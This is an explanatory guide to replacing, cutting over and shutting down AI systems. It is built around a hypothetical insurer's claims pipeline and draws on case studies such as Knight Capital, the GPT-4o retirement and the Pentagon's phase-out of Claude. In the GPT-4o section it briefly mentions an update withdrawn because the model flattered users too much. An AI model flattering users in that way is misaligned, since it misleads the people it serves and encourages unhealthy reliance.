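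Format is again the weak point. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, which used 128,000 labelled cases, found that the meaning of instructions transferred reliably, but the parts that enforce an output format did not. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), a study of open-source applications, found that some replacements also reject settings that the old model accepted, such as a limit on answer length. The insurer should therefore start with its old prompt, check the output format first, and rewrite the rest only if the tests show a need.

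### How one company chose a replacement

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model nearing retirement. Verint used the model in a service that answers questions from a company's own documents, mainly for call-centre staff, and handles 5.3 million chats a month. The service had to return answers in a fixed format and indicate when it could not answer.

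Eleven models had passed the company's checks on cost, privacy, licensing and legal risk. The team then eliminated candidates in stages:

- Two OpenAI models could not keep to the required format. A model from Alibaba's Qwen family had the same problem, but adding examples to the prompt fixed it.
- Three models were not clearly more accurate than the old one.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accurate but too slow, with typical response times of 1.7 to 1.9 seconds compared with 1.1 to 1.2 for the old model.
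- One Qwen model produced more unwanted phrases, such as "according to", when it reasoned before answering, so the team used it with reasoning switched off.

The team preferred "I don't know" to a wrong answer, but did not want the model to say it too often. On Verint's own test questions, the old model declined to answer 11.7 per cent of the time, and the main replacement, Qwen3-32B, declined 3.2 per cent of the time. The replacement's share of correct answers was also about 10 percentage points higher, so in this case the extra answers were mostly useful, though a fall like this can also mean that a new model is guessing.

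The team did not choose the most accurate candidate, Claude 4.5 Haiku, because it cost more and was not available in every region. The old prompt worked better than expected. When the team used an automatic tool to adapt it for another candidate, accuracy on one set of questions fell by about 3 points.

The procedure covers format, refusals, speed and style, which many specifications leave out. Its main weakness is that it compares only how many questions each model answered correctly. The team used fewer than 300 questions to estimate this difference and did not report which ones the old model had answered correctly and the new one got wrong. A customer who often asks one of those questions could still find that the service has become worse.

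### Compare the old and new systems case by case

The insurer can combine Verint's list of qualities with a count of negative flips. It should start by writing down what it will accept, because people who have already seen the results, and perhaps paid for the new system, will find reasons to accept them. For the new Reader, the limits and results might look like this:

| Daily figure | Old Reader | Limit for the new Reader | Result |
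|---|---|---|---|
| Misread claims | 200 | 180 | 150 |
| Newly misread claims | | 100 | 70 |
| Claims in a format that the Payer rejects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claims referred because of fraud ratings | 300 | 350 | 500 |
| Bad payments that get past the Monitor | 10 | 10 | 46 |

The new Reader passes every test of its own work, but it fails both tests of whether the systems that depend on it, the Fraud Scorer and the Monitor, still work properly. The insurer should not switch until it has dealt with both.

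#### Record real claims while the old system still works

Test cases should come from recordings of real traffic, which need to include the exact input, the old Reader's output and how long the Reader took. The recordings should cover busy days and rare kinds of claim as well as an ordinary week. Since claims contain personal details, the insurer also has to settle who may store the recordings and whether it may send them to a new supplier.

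If the old Reader runs on a hosted model, the insurer must finish recording before the provider withdraws that model. Kim found that most migrations came only after the shutdown, when it was too late for this comparison. Only 4.5 per cent of the code changes studied had descriptions that mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, although 11 per cent added some kind of check to the code.

#### Run both on the same claims

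In a side-by-side test, the insurer sends every claim to both the old Reader and the new one. The rest of the line uses only the old Reader's output, and the insurer stores the new Reader's output for comparison.

Staff need to read only the claims on which the Readers disagree. If each claim has one correct reading, a claim can go from right to wrong only if the output changes. In the example, 190 claims a day change between right and wrong, and both Readers could misread up to 80 more in different ways. Staff would therefore check at most 270 of the 10,000 claims, which is less than a quarter of a day's work. They would miss claims that both Readers misread in the same way, but those aren't regressions.

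A small sample gives only a rough estimate. In 1,000 claims, the insurer should expect about 7 regressions, but it could easily find anywhere from 2 to 12 by chance. In 10,000 claims, it should find between 54 and 86.

If the systems can answer the same input differently from one run to the next, the number of times each one processes a claim also matters. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked two versions of a Llama model 2,000 questions ten times each. A comparison based on one answer from each version missed 42 per cent of the questions whose results had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise. In Xu and Wu's data, a single pair of answers would have revealed only 87 of the 202 reliable regressions. Running every claim three times and then repeating only the doubtful ones many more times takes fewer runs than repeating every claim that often.

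The insurer should also break down the results by type of claim. In Cacioli's comparison, the newer Llama model scored 1.6 points higher on average than the older one. It did better in economics, law and psychology but worse in physics. A new Reader could likewise do better on car claims, which are common, but worse on injury claims, which are rare and more serious.

The Payer is harder to test this way than the Reader because it takes actions, so the new Payer needs stand-ins for the bank and customers. The test should compare the steps each Payer takes as well as its decisions. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, a guide by staff at the consultancy Thoughtworks, warn that an agent can reach the right answer by a faulty route and fail the next time. A side-by-side test can't show how customers would react to the new Payer, since they see only the old one's decisions.

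#### Retest everything that uses the output

Next, the insurer feeds the new Reader's output into copies of the Fraud Scorer, the Payer and the Monitor, and compares their results with the usual ones. If it decides to retrain the Fraud Scorer, it can run the new Reader over old claims for which it already knows whether there was fraud. It then repeats the whole comparison.

Checking that each program still runs is not enough. Kim found applications whose ordinary-looking results concealed errors from a retired model, including one that identified every dog as a golden retriever.

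Dependents in other companies have to run their own tests, so the insurer should send them samples of the new output well before the change. It can't do this for undeclared dependents, so the best protection for them is to keep the format and meaning of each field the same, even where the new Reader could offer something better.

The tests should include hostile input as well. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that an update can also cause regressions in robustness. A new model may handle an ordinary input correctly, as the old one did, but give the wrong answer when an attacker alters it slightly. For the insurer, this means including known fraud attempts among the recorded claims.

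### Compatibility against improvement

An owner could avoid regressions by copying the old system exactly, but the copy would keep all the old errors. Yan and colleagues instead trained new image classifiers to imitate the old one, especially on images that it got right. Their best version of this method cut the negative flip rate from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent but raised the overall error rate slightly, from 30.29 to 30.47 per cent. Averaging the answers of many models gave lower rates on both measures, but required about 16 times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

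Imitation can also preserve adjustments made for individual users. *Heirloom* (2026) studies personal settings that a phone's AI model has learned from its owner. When researchers copied those settings onto an updated model, accuracy fell by 7.2 points, and 18 of 19 users got worse results. When they instead trained the updated model to reproduce the old one's answers to stored inputs, accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Even so, the negative flip rate was 13 per cent.

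The insurer can't retrain a hosted model in this way unless the provider allows it. The insurer could place a small program after the new Reader to merge the lines of each repair bill, as the old Reader did. The Fraud Scorer would then work as before, and the Payer could still use the itemised version. But somebody would have to maintain that program, and a series of such corrections can lead to the deadlock that Sculley and colleagues described. The insurer should therefore set a date for removing the program, after the Fraud Scorer's retraining.

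If each correction prevents an amount of harm b and each regression causes an amount c, accepting 70 regressions in return for 120 corrections is worthwhile when 120b is greater than 70c. A regression must therefore cause less than about 1.7 times the harm that a correction prevents. A regression that makes an injured customer wait a month could easily exceed that limit. The calculation should also include the 200 extra referrals and the 36 extra bad payments until the insurer has fixed their causes.

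Some of the old system's behaviour should not be preserved. If the old Reader often misread older customers' handwriting, and the Fraud Scorer learned to give their claims higher fraud scores as a result, a replacement that kept this behaviour for compatibility would continue to treat those customers unfairly.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

The owner and the users may also disagree about what counts as an improvement. GPT-4o was the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT for 451 days. OpenAI removed it when GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025, then restored it after users protested. The company later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move their work and that some preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

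Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed 61,846 posts on X with the campaign's hashtag, #keep4o. People wrote about how the model talked with them and about relationships they felt they had formed with it over long use. They also questioned whether the newer models were an adequate replacement and whether OpenAI had made its decisions reasonably. Accuracy tests measure none of these things, so comparing how often the models answered correctly would not have predicted the protest.

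The posts can't show how many users felt this way, because Wu collected only messages from people who used the campaign's hashtag. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts into categories, and models can misclassify short and ironic messages. So the study is better evidence of the reasons people gave than of how common those reasons were.

OpenAI regarded some of the same qualities as faults. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users too much, and it later listed a reduction in "unhealthy" emotional reliance among the improvements in GPT-5. Some users may therefore have missed behaviour that the company had set out to reduce. Better testing can't settle such a disagreement, but asking users beforehand would have revealed it while OpenAI could still change its plans.

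An insurer's customers are unlikely to grow attached to the Payer, but they may notice if its letters become colder or harder to understand. Staff may rely on the short explanation it attaches to each referral. Before replacing the Payer, the insurer could show both groups examples from the old and new versions, without saying which is which, and ask what they would miss.

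## Move the work to the new system

A replacement that has passed every test can still fail on the day the work moves to it. For example, someone may install it on only some of the machines, or half-finished tasks may get lost between the two systems. Suppose the insurer has dealt with the problems it found in testing and is ready to start using the new Reader.

### Four ways to cut over

| Method | Main cost | Failure it invites | When to roll back |
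|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | A pause in the work, and experts on hand for the first days | A fault affects every claim | Errors pass an agreed limit in the first hours |
| Small shares of traffic | Weeks of running and maintaining two Readers | Rare faults don't show up in a small share | The new Reader's claims go wrong clearly more often than the old Reader's |
| Function by function | Temporary links between old and new parts | Claims get lost or altered as they cross between the two | One kind of document goes wrong, and only that kind goes back |
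| Both running on every claim | About twice the processing cost, and staff to compare results | Both systems act on the same claim | The two disagree more often than they did in testing |

Moving everything at once is the simplest method and avoids maintaining two versions, but it exposes every customer to any fault until someone notices it. Suppose the new Reader causes a bad payment on 5 per cent of claims and the staff take four hours to notice. About 83 bad payments go out if the insurer has moved all its claims, compared with about one if it has moved 1 per cent of them.

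Engineers often call the small-share method a canary release. It can miss rare faults because a small share contains few rare cases. At 1 per cent, the new Reader handles 100 claims a day. A fault that affects 1 claim in 5,000 would appear about once every 50 days, but about twice a day after the full move. The insurer should therefore raise the share in steps and decide beforehand how many claims each step needs.

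It should also choose the claims at random, because a share made up of easy ones will make the new Reader look better than it is. Each customer should stay with one Reader throughout. Otherwise, if a customer sends in the same repair bill twice, the two Readers may record it differently and the Payer may not recognise the duplicate.

The insurer could move function by function, giving the new Reader printed forms first, then repair bills, then handwritten letters. This suits systems too large to replace in one go. But a claim may contain both a form and a letter, so engineers have to write a program that combines the old and new Readers' results. They can easily test this program too little because it's needed only during the move. Owners also tend to leave the hardest functions until last, so the move can stall and leave them maintaining both systems for years.

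Running both Readers on every claim works like the earlier side-by-side test, except that the rest of the line now uses the new Reader's output, and the old Reader's output serves as a check. This allows the fastest rollback, because the old Reader is already running and has processed every claim. Running both works for the Reader because reading a claim twice harms nobody. Two Payers could pay the same customer twice, so only one should have a key to the bank.

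Whichever method it chooses, the insurer should set in advance the limit that triggers a rollback, as it did for the tests, and name a person who can order one without calling a meeting.

### Why a rollback can fail

A rollback can fail if the data or the surrounding systems have changed since the cutover. Suppose the new Reader has handled every claim for two weeks when the insurer discovers that it misreads injury claims.

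By then, the line has stored 140,000 claims that list each line of a repair bill separately. Programs written for the old Reader's merged bills may reject these claims or mistake the first line for the total. The insurer can't delete two weeks of claims, so it needs a program to convert them, ideally written before the emergency.

The insurer has also retrained the Fraud Scorer on the new Reader's output, so the Fraud Scorer's ratings will be unreliable if the old Reader comes back alone. The insurer would have to restore the old Fraud Scorer and the old Monitor settings at the same time. If another company copies the Reader's output and has adapted its own programs to the new format, the insurer can't reverse that. It also can't take back the payments and letters it has already sent.

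Sometimes the old version can't be restored. The provider may have retired the old hosted model, or the insurer may have revoked the old Reader's access keys to save trouble later.

Preparation can keep a rollback possible for longer. Before the move, engineers can change each dependent system so that it accepts both formats. During the move, the line can store every claim in both. The insurer can also keep the old Reader, the old Fraud Scorer and the old Monitor settings as a set, so that nobody restores one without the others. While only 1 per cent of claims have moved, the insurer can roll back as a test to see whether the claims in progress survive.

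All this costs money and leaves old parts in place, so the insurer should set a date after which it will repair the new Reader instead of returning to the old one. It should then remove the old parts properly. A trading firm that left old code on its servers for nine years lost more than $460 million when the code started running again.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its losses on 1 August 2012 came from a mistake in installing new software, according to the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. The software was a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges.

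The preparations for the accident took years:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg, but left the code in place.
2. In 2005, engineers moved the part of the code that counted how many shares Knight had already traded. Power Peg had relied on this count to know when an order was complete. Nobody tested whether it still worked.
3. In 2012, engineers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. They reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. They meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time.
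4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight. Knight had no rule that a second person should check, and nobody noticed.

When orders with the flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges because its mechanism for stopping no longer worked. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares. It eventually lost about $10 million for each minute of the fault.

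Knight had installed the code in stages, but those stages didn't move any work to the new function. The exchange's programme started only on 1 August, so Knight couldn't try the function on a few real orders before then.

#### How removing the new code made it worse

While the router was still trading, Knight's staff tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The rollback failed because incoming orders still carried the flag, which switched on Power Peg in the old code. Those seven servers then began malfunctioning in the same way as the eighth. If orders were reaching all eight servers evenly, the rollback raised the share that went wrong from one in eight to all of them.

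The old code had been harmless for years only because nobody set the flag. To work, the rollback would also have had to clear the flag on every order. Disconnecting the router from the market would have been simpler and safer, since the staff didn't yet know what was wrong. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

#### The checks that could have prevented it

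Knight had a warning well before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

The SEC found that Knight could have prevented the losses with a simple second check of the installation or by including those emails in its monitoring. Testing Power Peg again in 2005 could have revealed that it no longer stopped when it should. Knight also lacked a control that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. Senior staff saw an unusual position building up when the market opened, but the tool they were watching could not stop the trading.

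Knight had also had a similar, smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

The insurer's easiest precautions are to give every new setting a new name and to make each machine report its version before it receives any work. If seven machines report the new version and one reports the old, the insurer should not begin the cutover.

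### How much notice providers give

When a provider retires a hosted model, the customer has to cut over by the provider's deadline and can't roll back afterwards. The promised notice varies:

| Provider | Promised notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialised ones, and sometimes only two weeks for previews | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: three months, ending on 14 January 2027 |
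| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days, ending on 22 January 2027 |
| Google | An "earliest" date for generally available models, and at least two weeks for previews | Gemini 2.0 Flash: date moved from 31 March to 1 June 2026 |

The three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 looks like a breach of the six-month promise, and a poster on OpenAI's community forum complained in a thread title of a shutdown "without required notice". OpenAI reserves the right to move faster when safety or compliance requires it, but it cited neither in its announcement. Customers should therefore not count on getting the full promised period.

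Anthropic's 60 days leave the insurer little room. Suppose it needs three weeks to record claims and compare the models, two weeks to retrain and retest the Fraud Scorer, and four weeks to move the claims a share at a time. That makes 63 days. Even if the insurer saved a week, it would have only four days after the move to roll back before the old model disappeared.

The insurer can gain time by starting before the notice arrives. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives a date for each current model before which the company does not intend to retire it. For Claude Opus 5.5, that date is 22 September 2027. Customers can also download a record of which models each of their access keys calls. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in a form that a program can check. Customers who buy a model through another company's cloud should check that company's dates, because some of those companies set their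 own.

A provider can also redirect requests instead of refusing them. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* summarises a Google notice of 1 December 2026 that announces retirements and "automatic routing" for some Gemini models. If this routing sends requests for a retired model to its successor, applications will keep running, but they will switch to the successor all at once, perhaps without their owners knowing.

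### Most developers move after the deadline

Kim studied what developers do as a model's retirement approaches. Kim searched GitHub's dated records of changes to public software for descriptions that named a retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model and used words such as "deprecated" or "migrate". The search found 22,555 changes in 17,703 projects between 2024 and September 2026. Of these, 5,139 matched an official retirement, and 3,933 concerned models that had already been retired.

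Automatic matching makes mistakes, so two graduate researchers independently read the same 300 changes, with equal numbers for each provider before and after the shutdown date. They agreed that only 62 per cent were genuine moves away from the retired model. Many of the others just updated a list of models or some documentation. These false matches were more common before the shutdown, so the uncorrected share of late changes, 72 per cent, was too low. After correction, Kim estimates that 82 per cent of migrations came after the shutdown, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 79 to 84.

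Half of the matched changes came more than 39 days after the shutdown. Of the changes made after the shutdown, only 9 per cent came within a week and 27 per cent within a month. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones.

#### Late did not always mean broken

In the study's summary, Kim says the late changes came after the application had started to fail, but the sample supports this for only some of them. Among genuine migrations after the shutdown, the two readers classed 40 per cent as repairs to a working product, 45 per cent as planned changes that mentioned no breakage, and 14 per cent as tidying up lists of models. Some applications were probably not in use, and some developers may have fixed a fault without mentioning it. Since 82 per cent of migrations came after the shutdown, about a third of all migrations were clearly repairs made after the model had gone.

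The study also covers only public projects, many of which may have no paying customers. An insurer with a support contract might do better. On the other hand, the study misses projects that broke and never recovered, because they left no change to count, and projects whose developers didn't name the model. GitHub's search returned only part of the results for the busiest months.

#### What longer notice changes

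When OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would close its Assistants API, an interface for building assistants, 13 per cent of migrations were late. For six Anthropic retirements with 60 to 114 days' notice, 79 to 98 per cent of migrations were late.

Kim estimates that making the notice 2.7 times as long cuts the odds of a late migration by about three quarters. By the same formula, doubling it cuts the odds by about 60 per cent. When most migrations are late, the share that are late falls by much less than the odds do. If 90 per cent are late, the odds are 9 to 1. Doubling the notice lowers the odds to about 3.5 to 1, so 78 per cent are still late.

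The size of the effect is uncertain because the Assistants API accounts for much of the contrast. Developers leaving it had to rewrite code, not just change a model's name, and that alone may have made them plan ahead. In four OpenAI retirements with about six months' notice, between 59 and 97 per cent of projects were late. Longer notice probably helps, but six months was not enough for most of these projects.

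A firm date seems to matter too. In the week after three of Anthropic's shutdowns, developers made 25 times as many fixes as in a normal week before. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose shutdown date Google moved, they made 23 to 29 changes a week from February to July, with no jump at the original date or the new one. Kim could not tell whether Google had switched the model off gradually or whether fewer of these projects depended on it.

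#### Silent failures and names in the code

In 8 per cent of the genuine migrations (14 of 180), the application had hidden the failure. Programmers often write code that catches an error and shows the user something harmless, such as an apology, an empty result or a demonstration page. When the model disappeared, that code made the application appear to work. One developer found that its AI analysis had been failing unnoticed for weeks. Code that handles such an error should also alert someone who can fix it.

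In 94 per cent of the projects, the developers had written the model's name directly into the program, so changing it meant editing the source code. In about a quarter, they had to change it in three or more files. The amount of work depended on what else they had built around the model:

| Kind of application | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the model a prompt and uses the answer | 2 | 6 |
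| Lets the model use tools or act as an agent | 5 | 63 |
| Searches documents and gives the results to the model | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a version of the model with extra training | 14 | 693 |

The last kind needs the most work because the extra training was done on the old model, and developers have to repeat it on the new one. These figures include only changes to code, so retraining the Fraud Scorer would be additional work.

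#### Why an abstraction layer did not help them move in time

An abstraction layer is software between an application and its models that lets a developer change models in one place. Only 3 per cent of the migrations came from projects that already had one. Of those, 70 per cent were late, compared with 72 per cent of the rest. A layer makes the change easier, but developers still have to find out that it is due. Kim notes that the provider sends its warning to whoever created the account, possibly a contractor who has since left, and that several developers learned of the retirement from an error message.

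Kim concludes that having a layer makes the fix smaller, but the evidence is mixed. Projects with a layer added a median of 20 lines, compared with 164 in projects that built one during the migration. But projects with no layer added only 8. Those projects may have been smaller applications with less to change, and the study did not compare projects of similar size.

Developers were also no more likely to migrate on time after they had been through one retirement. In the 85 projects that went through more than one, 73 per cent of migrations were late the first time and 73 per cent were late afterwards, although developers made the fixes sooner in later retirements. Only 8 per cent of developers left the provider that had retired their model for a different one.

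Kim suggests an automatic check that compares the model names in a program with the providers' lists and blocks new releases as a shutdown date approaches. The insurer could build one in a day or two if it kept all its model names in one settings file. It would also need to decide who has to act when the check fails.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US Department of Defense spent much of 2026 replacing Anthropic's Claude, although Anthropic had not retired the model. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline to stop using the company's products, and in early March the department formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

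An internal Pentagon memo of 6 March gave military commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's AI technology, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Contractors had the same period to stop using Claude on Pentagon work and certify that they had stopped. The memo allowed exemptions only for critical work with no alternative. Franklin Turner, a contracts lawyer quoted in Reuters' *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026), expected many exemption requests because few suppliers can be sure that nothing from Anthropic remains in their supply chain.

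The memo also told officials to give priority to systems that support nuclear weapons and missile defence. That order makes sense if Claude itself is the danger, but it is the wrong order for a cutover, because an owner would normally start where mistakes do least harm and apply the lessons to the critical systems later.

#### Why it took so long

Claude was the first AI model approved for the military's classified networks, and in March it was still the only one in use there. Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving operations in Iran to another model (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by 1 May the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified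 systems.

Any system that had run on Claude then needed a new security certificate. Military Times reported that one contractor said this could take months, while Joe Saunders, who runs a company that supplies the government, estimated 12 to 18 months. The whole phase-out took a little over seven months, so either his estimate was too high for at least some systems or officials found a quicker route.

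The software around the model also had to change. Palantir's Maven platform combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence, and helps identify targets. Developers had built many of its prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one person familiar with the work said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Elsewhere, developers stood to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data, and some staff went back to searching by hand in Excel.

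Many of the people who had to carry out the order didn't want to. Some staff delayed because they were still using Claude to create workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between moving fully to another model and keeping an easy way back. Keeping that option is normally prudent, but here it also gave people a reason not to finish the move. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation, MeriTalk reported, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October.

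#### When Claude was actually gone

The late-August deadline passed with Claude still in use. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported his remarks. On 5 October the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The public statements cover different things:

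| Who spoke | What they said | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Michael, 10 September | All the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" | Maven and Palantir only |
| Michael, 10 September | About 90 per cent had moved | The military's classified systems, as Vincent reported it |
| People familiar with the matter, in the BBC's report of 5 October | Claude was in use as recently as the week before | The department as a whole, including intelligence work and operations against Iran |
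| Several of the BBC's sources | Claude was part of Maven, and staff used it there for intelligence | Maven, but without a date |
| A department official, 5 October | The department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" | The department as a whole |

These statements can all be true. If Maven had moved by the summer and a tenth of the classified work had not, people elsewhere in the department could still have been using Claude at the end of September. The BBC's sources would contradict Michael only if they had said that Claude was still running in Maven that autumn, and the report gives no date for that use. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, also said in October that the replacement was complete and had not disrupted operations. Both men had an interest in saying so, since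 Michael was answering for the department's decision and Palantir sells the ability to switch between models.

The BBC could not establish why the department missed its deadline. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the BBC that the delay showed such models are "not just plug and play".

#### Did it go well?

Michael said that the change had "been great", and that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. In March, though, one contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The models had changed by September, so both could be right. Neither gave figures for errors before and after the move, so outsiders can't tell whether it caused regressions.

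Michael also said that the department was wrong to rely on one model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic, because any supplier can fall behind. The phase-out supports his point, since it would probably have gone faster if a second model had already had its security certificate and working prompts for Maven in February. Contracts with more suppliers don't provide the certificate or the prompts, so a department that now uses several models still has to keep at least two of them ready for each critical task.

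## Settle duties and rights in advance

A provider's published notice period is only a policy unless a contract or a law makes it binding. Similarly, a claims manager who notices bad payments can stop the Payer only if somebody has given them the authority and the means. While a system is running, its owner and the people who depend on it should agree on who may order a stop, who will get notice and how early, who keeps the fallback ready, who pays, and who keeps which records.

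### What to agree

Reid and colleagues recommend that people who review an AI agent's work also be able to stop the agent, revoke its access to tools, roll back its pending actions or switch the work to manual operation. Otherwise, reviewers can approve or reject individual actions but can't do much about a faulty system.

A false alarm does little harm if the stop is short. Stopping the Payer for four hours would delay up to 1,700 claims, which the line could clear in less than a day with its spare capacity of 2,000 claims a day. The insurer can therefore let the manager on duty order a four-hour stop without asking anyone. The head of claims should have to confirm a longer stop, because it would do more harm to waiting customers.

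How early to warn someone depends on how long they need to act. The insurer needs about 63 days to move to a new hosted model, so it should ask the provider for at least 90 days' notice, which would leave almost four weeks for a rollback. If the insurer promises 60 days' notice to a company that copies the Reader's output but gets only 60 days itself, it must warn that company on the day it hears, before it has chosen a replacement.

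The parties should agree in advance who bears the costs of a stop, because the party that orders it often loses least. Suppose the hosted model costs 5 cents a claim and the contract refunds fees during an outage. For a three-day outage, the insurer would get back €1,500. Overtime to handle an extra 600 claims a day, at €10 each, would cost €18,000 over the same period and still leave most customers waiting. Few providers will accept liability for that, so the insurer should budget for its own fallback and use its bargaining power to get earlier notice. Inside the company, the team that wants a new Reader should pay for retraining the Fraud Scorer, so that it has a reason to consider that cost before ordering the change.

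Records matter most when the law requires the stop. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note on the US order of June 2026, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises customers to record when they suspended access and which model they used instead. It also advises them to check whether a supplier could keep sending requests to the suspended model unless the customer acts. A customer might have had a legal problem of its own if its foreign staff had reached the model through a forgotten internal tool.

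For the claims line, the whole agreement could fit on one page:

| | Planned stop of one of the four systems | Emergency stop of the Payer | Withdrawal of the hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may order it | The head of claims | The manager on duty for up to four hours, then the head of claims | The provider or a government |
| Who hears, and when | The bank, staff and companies that use the output: 10 working days before, or 60 days before a replacement or withdrawal | The bank at once, staff within 15 minutes, others within an hour | The insurer: 90 days before, or at once in an emergency. Its staff and dependents: the day the insurer hears, in an emergency |
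| Who keeps the fallback ready | The manager of the claims staff, who runs a full day of manual work every three months | The same manager | The same manager for the staff, and the head of IT for a second model |
| Who pays | The team that asked for the change | The claims department | The insurer pays for its fallback, and the provider refunds unused fees |
| What the insurer records | The order, the warnings sent, and every schedule and alarm it disabled | Who ordered the stop, when and why, and every unfinished payment | When its calls ended, the substitute model and that model's test results |
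| What the other party records | The bank: each instruction and the key that came with it | The bank: when it blocked the key, and any later instructions | The provider: which model version answered each call, and the reason for the withdrawal |

### Terms to ask a model provider for

The last column works only if the provider agrees to its part. The insurer should ask for:

- notice of changes to the model as well as its retirement, and no automatic move to a successor without the insurer's consent
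- a closed list of reasons for giving shorter notice
- regular updates during an unplanned stop on its cause and likely length
- access to the old model for comparison until the move is complete
- warnings sent to a shared address that several employees read

A small customer will probably have to accept the provider's standard terms, but it can compare terms before choosing a provider and treat each missing promise as a reason to keep a second model ready. A contract can require the provider to tell customers promptly what a government order covers, even though it can't require the provider to defy the order.

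### How the power to stop shrinks

A contract binds only the parties who sign it. Reid and colleagues sort arrangements of AI agents into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who can stop what | What to settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | That organisation can stop them all | Who inside it has the authority |
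| Federated governance: several organisations share rules | Each can stop its own agents, and the shared rules may let an operator suspend others | How fast members must obey a stop, and what happens to work in progress |
| Open environments: no common authority | Each owner can stop its own agents and refuse further contact | Only what the owner can enforce alone, such as expiry times and spending limits |

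The insurer's claims line belongs in the first tier even though it uses a hosted model, because Reid and colleagues treat an agent that runs on a vendor's model as jointly deployed by the organisation and the vendor. But the tier describes only the power to stop an agent, and the provider can still withdraw the model.

Suppose the insurer also joins a marketplace where its agent books car repairs with garages' agents. This is federated governance, which Reid and colleagues note requires common infrastructure, agreed standards and conditions of participation. If the insurer's agent stops after booking 40 repairs, the garages' agents will carry on with those repairs. The insurer can ask each garage to wait, but only the marketplace's operator could freeze all 40 bookings, and only if the members had given it that power.

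On the open internet, the insurer might not know whom to ask. Reid and colleagues say that organisations there should distrust strangers' agents by default, and contain and verify every interaction. For a shutdown, this means making only commitments that expire automatically. A repair booking that lapses after two days without confirmation would do less harm than one that stays open until somebody cancels it.

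Reid and colleagues say that an organisation enters a tier by choosing to operate there, but their own warning about customers suggests that it can also enter one without choosing to. If a customer submits a claim through a personal agent, the system now includes an agent that the insurer does not govern. When the Payer stops, that agent may resubmit the claim every few minutes. The insurer did not choose to add the agent, so its shutdown plan should assume that some customers will use one.

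### The EU AI Act

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, which include systems used in areas such as hiring, education and access to essential services, and safety components of regulated products. In July 2026, shortly before most of these duties were due to apply, the EU amended the Act to postpone them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The postponed provisions include Articles 14, 20, 25 and 26, which deal with stopping a system and with duties between companies, so these were law in late 2026 but not yet binding.

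The claims line is probably not high-risk under the Act, because the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but does not mention paying claims. Unless a lawyer concludes otherwise, the insurer will have to obtain by contract most of what the owner of a high-risk system would get under the Act.

#### Stopping, withdrawal and recall

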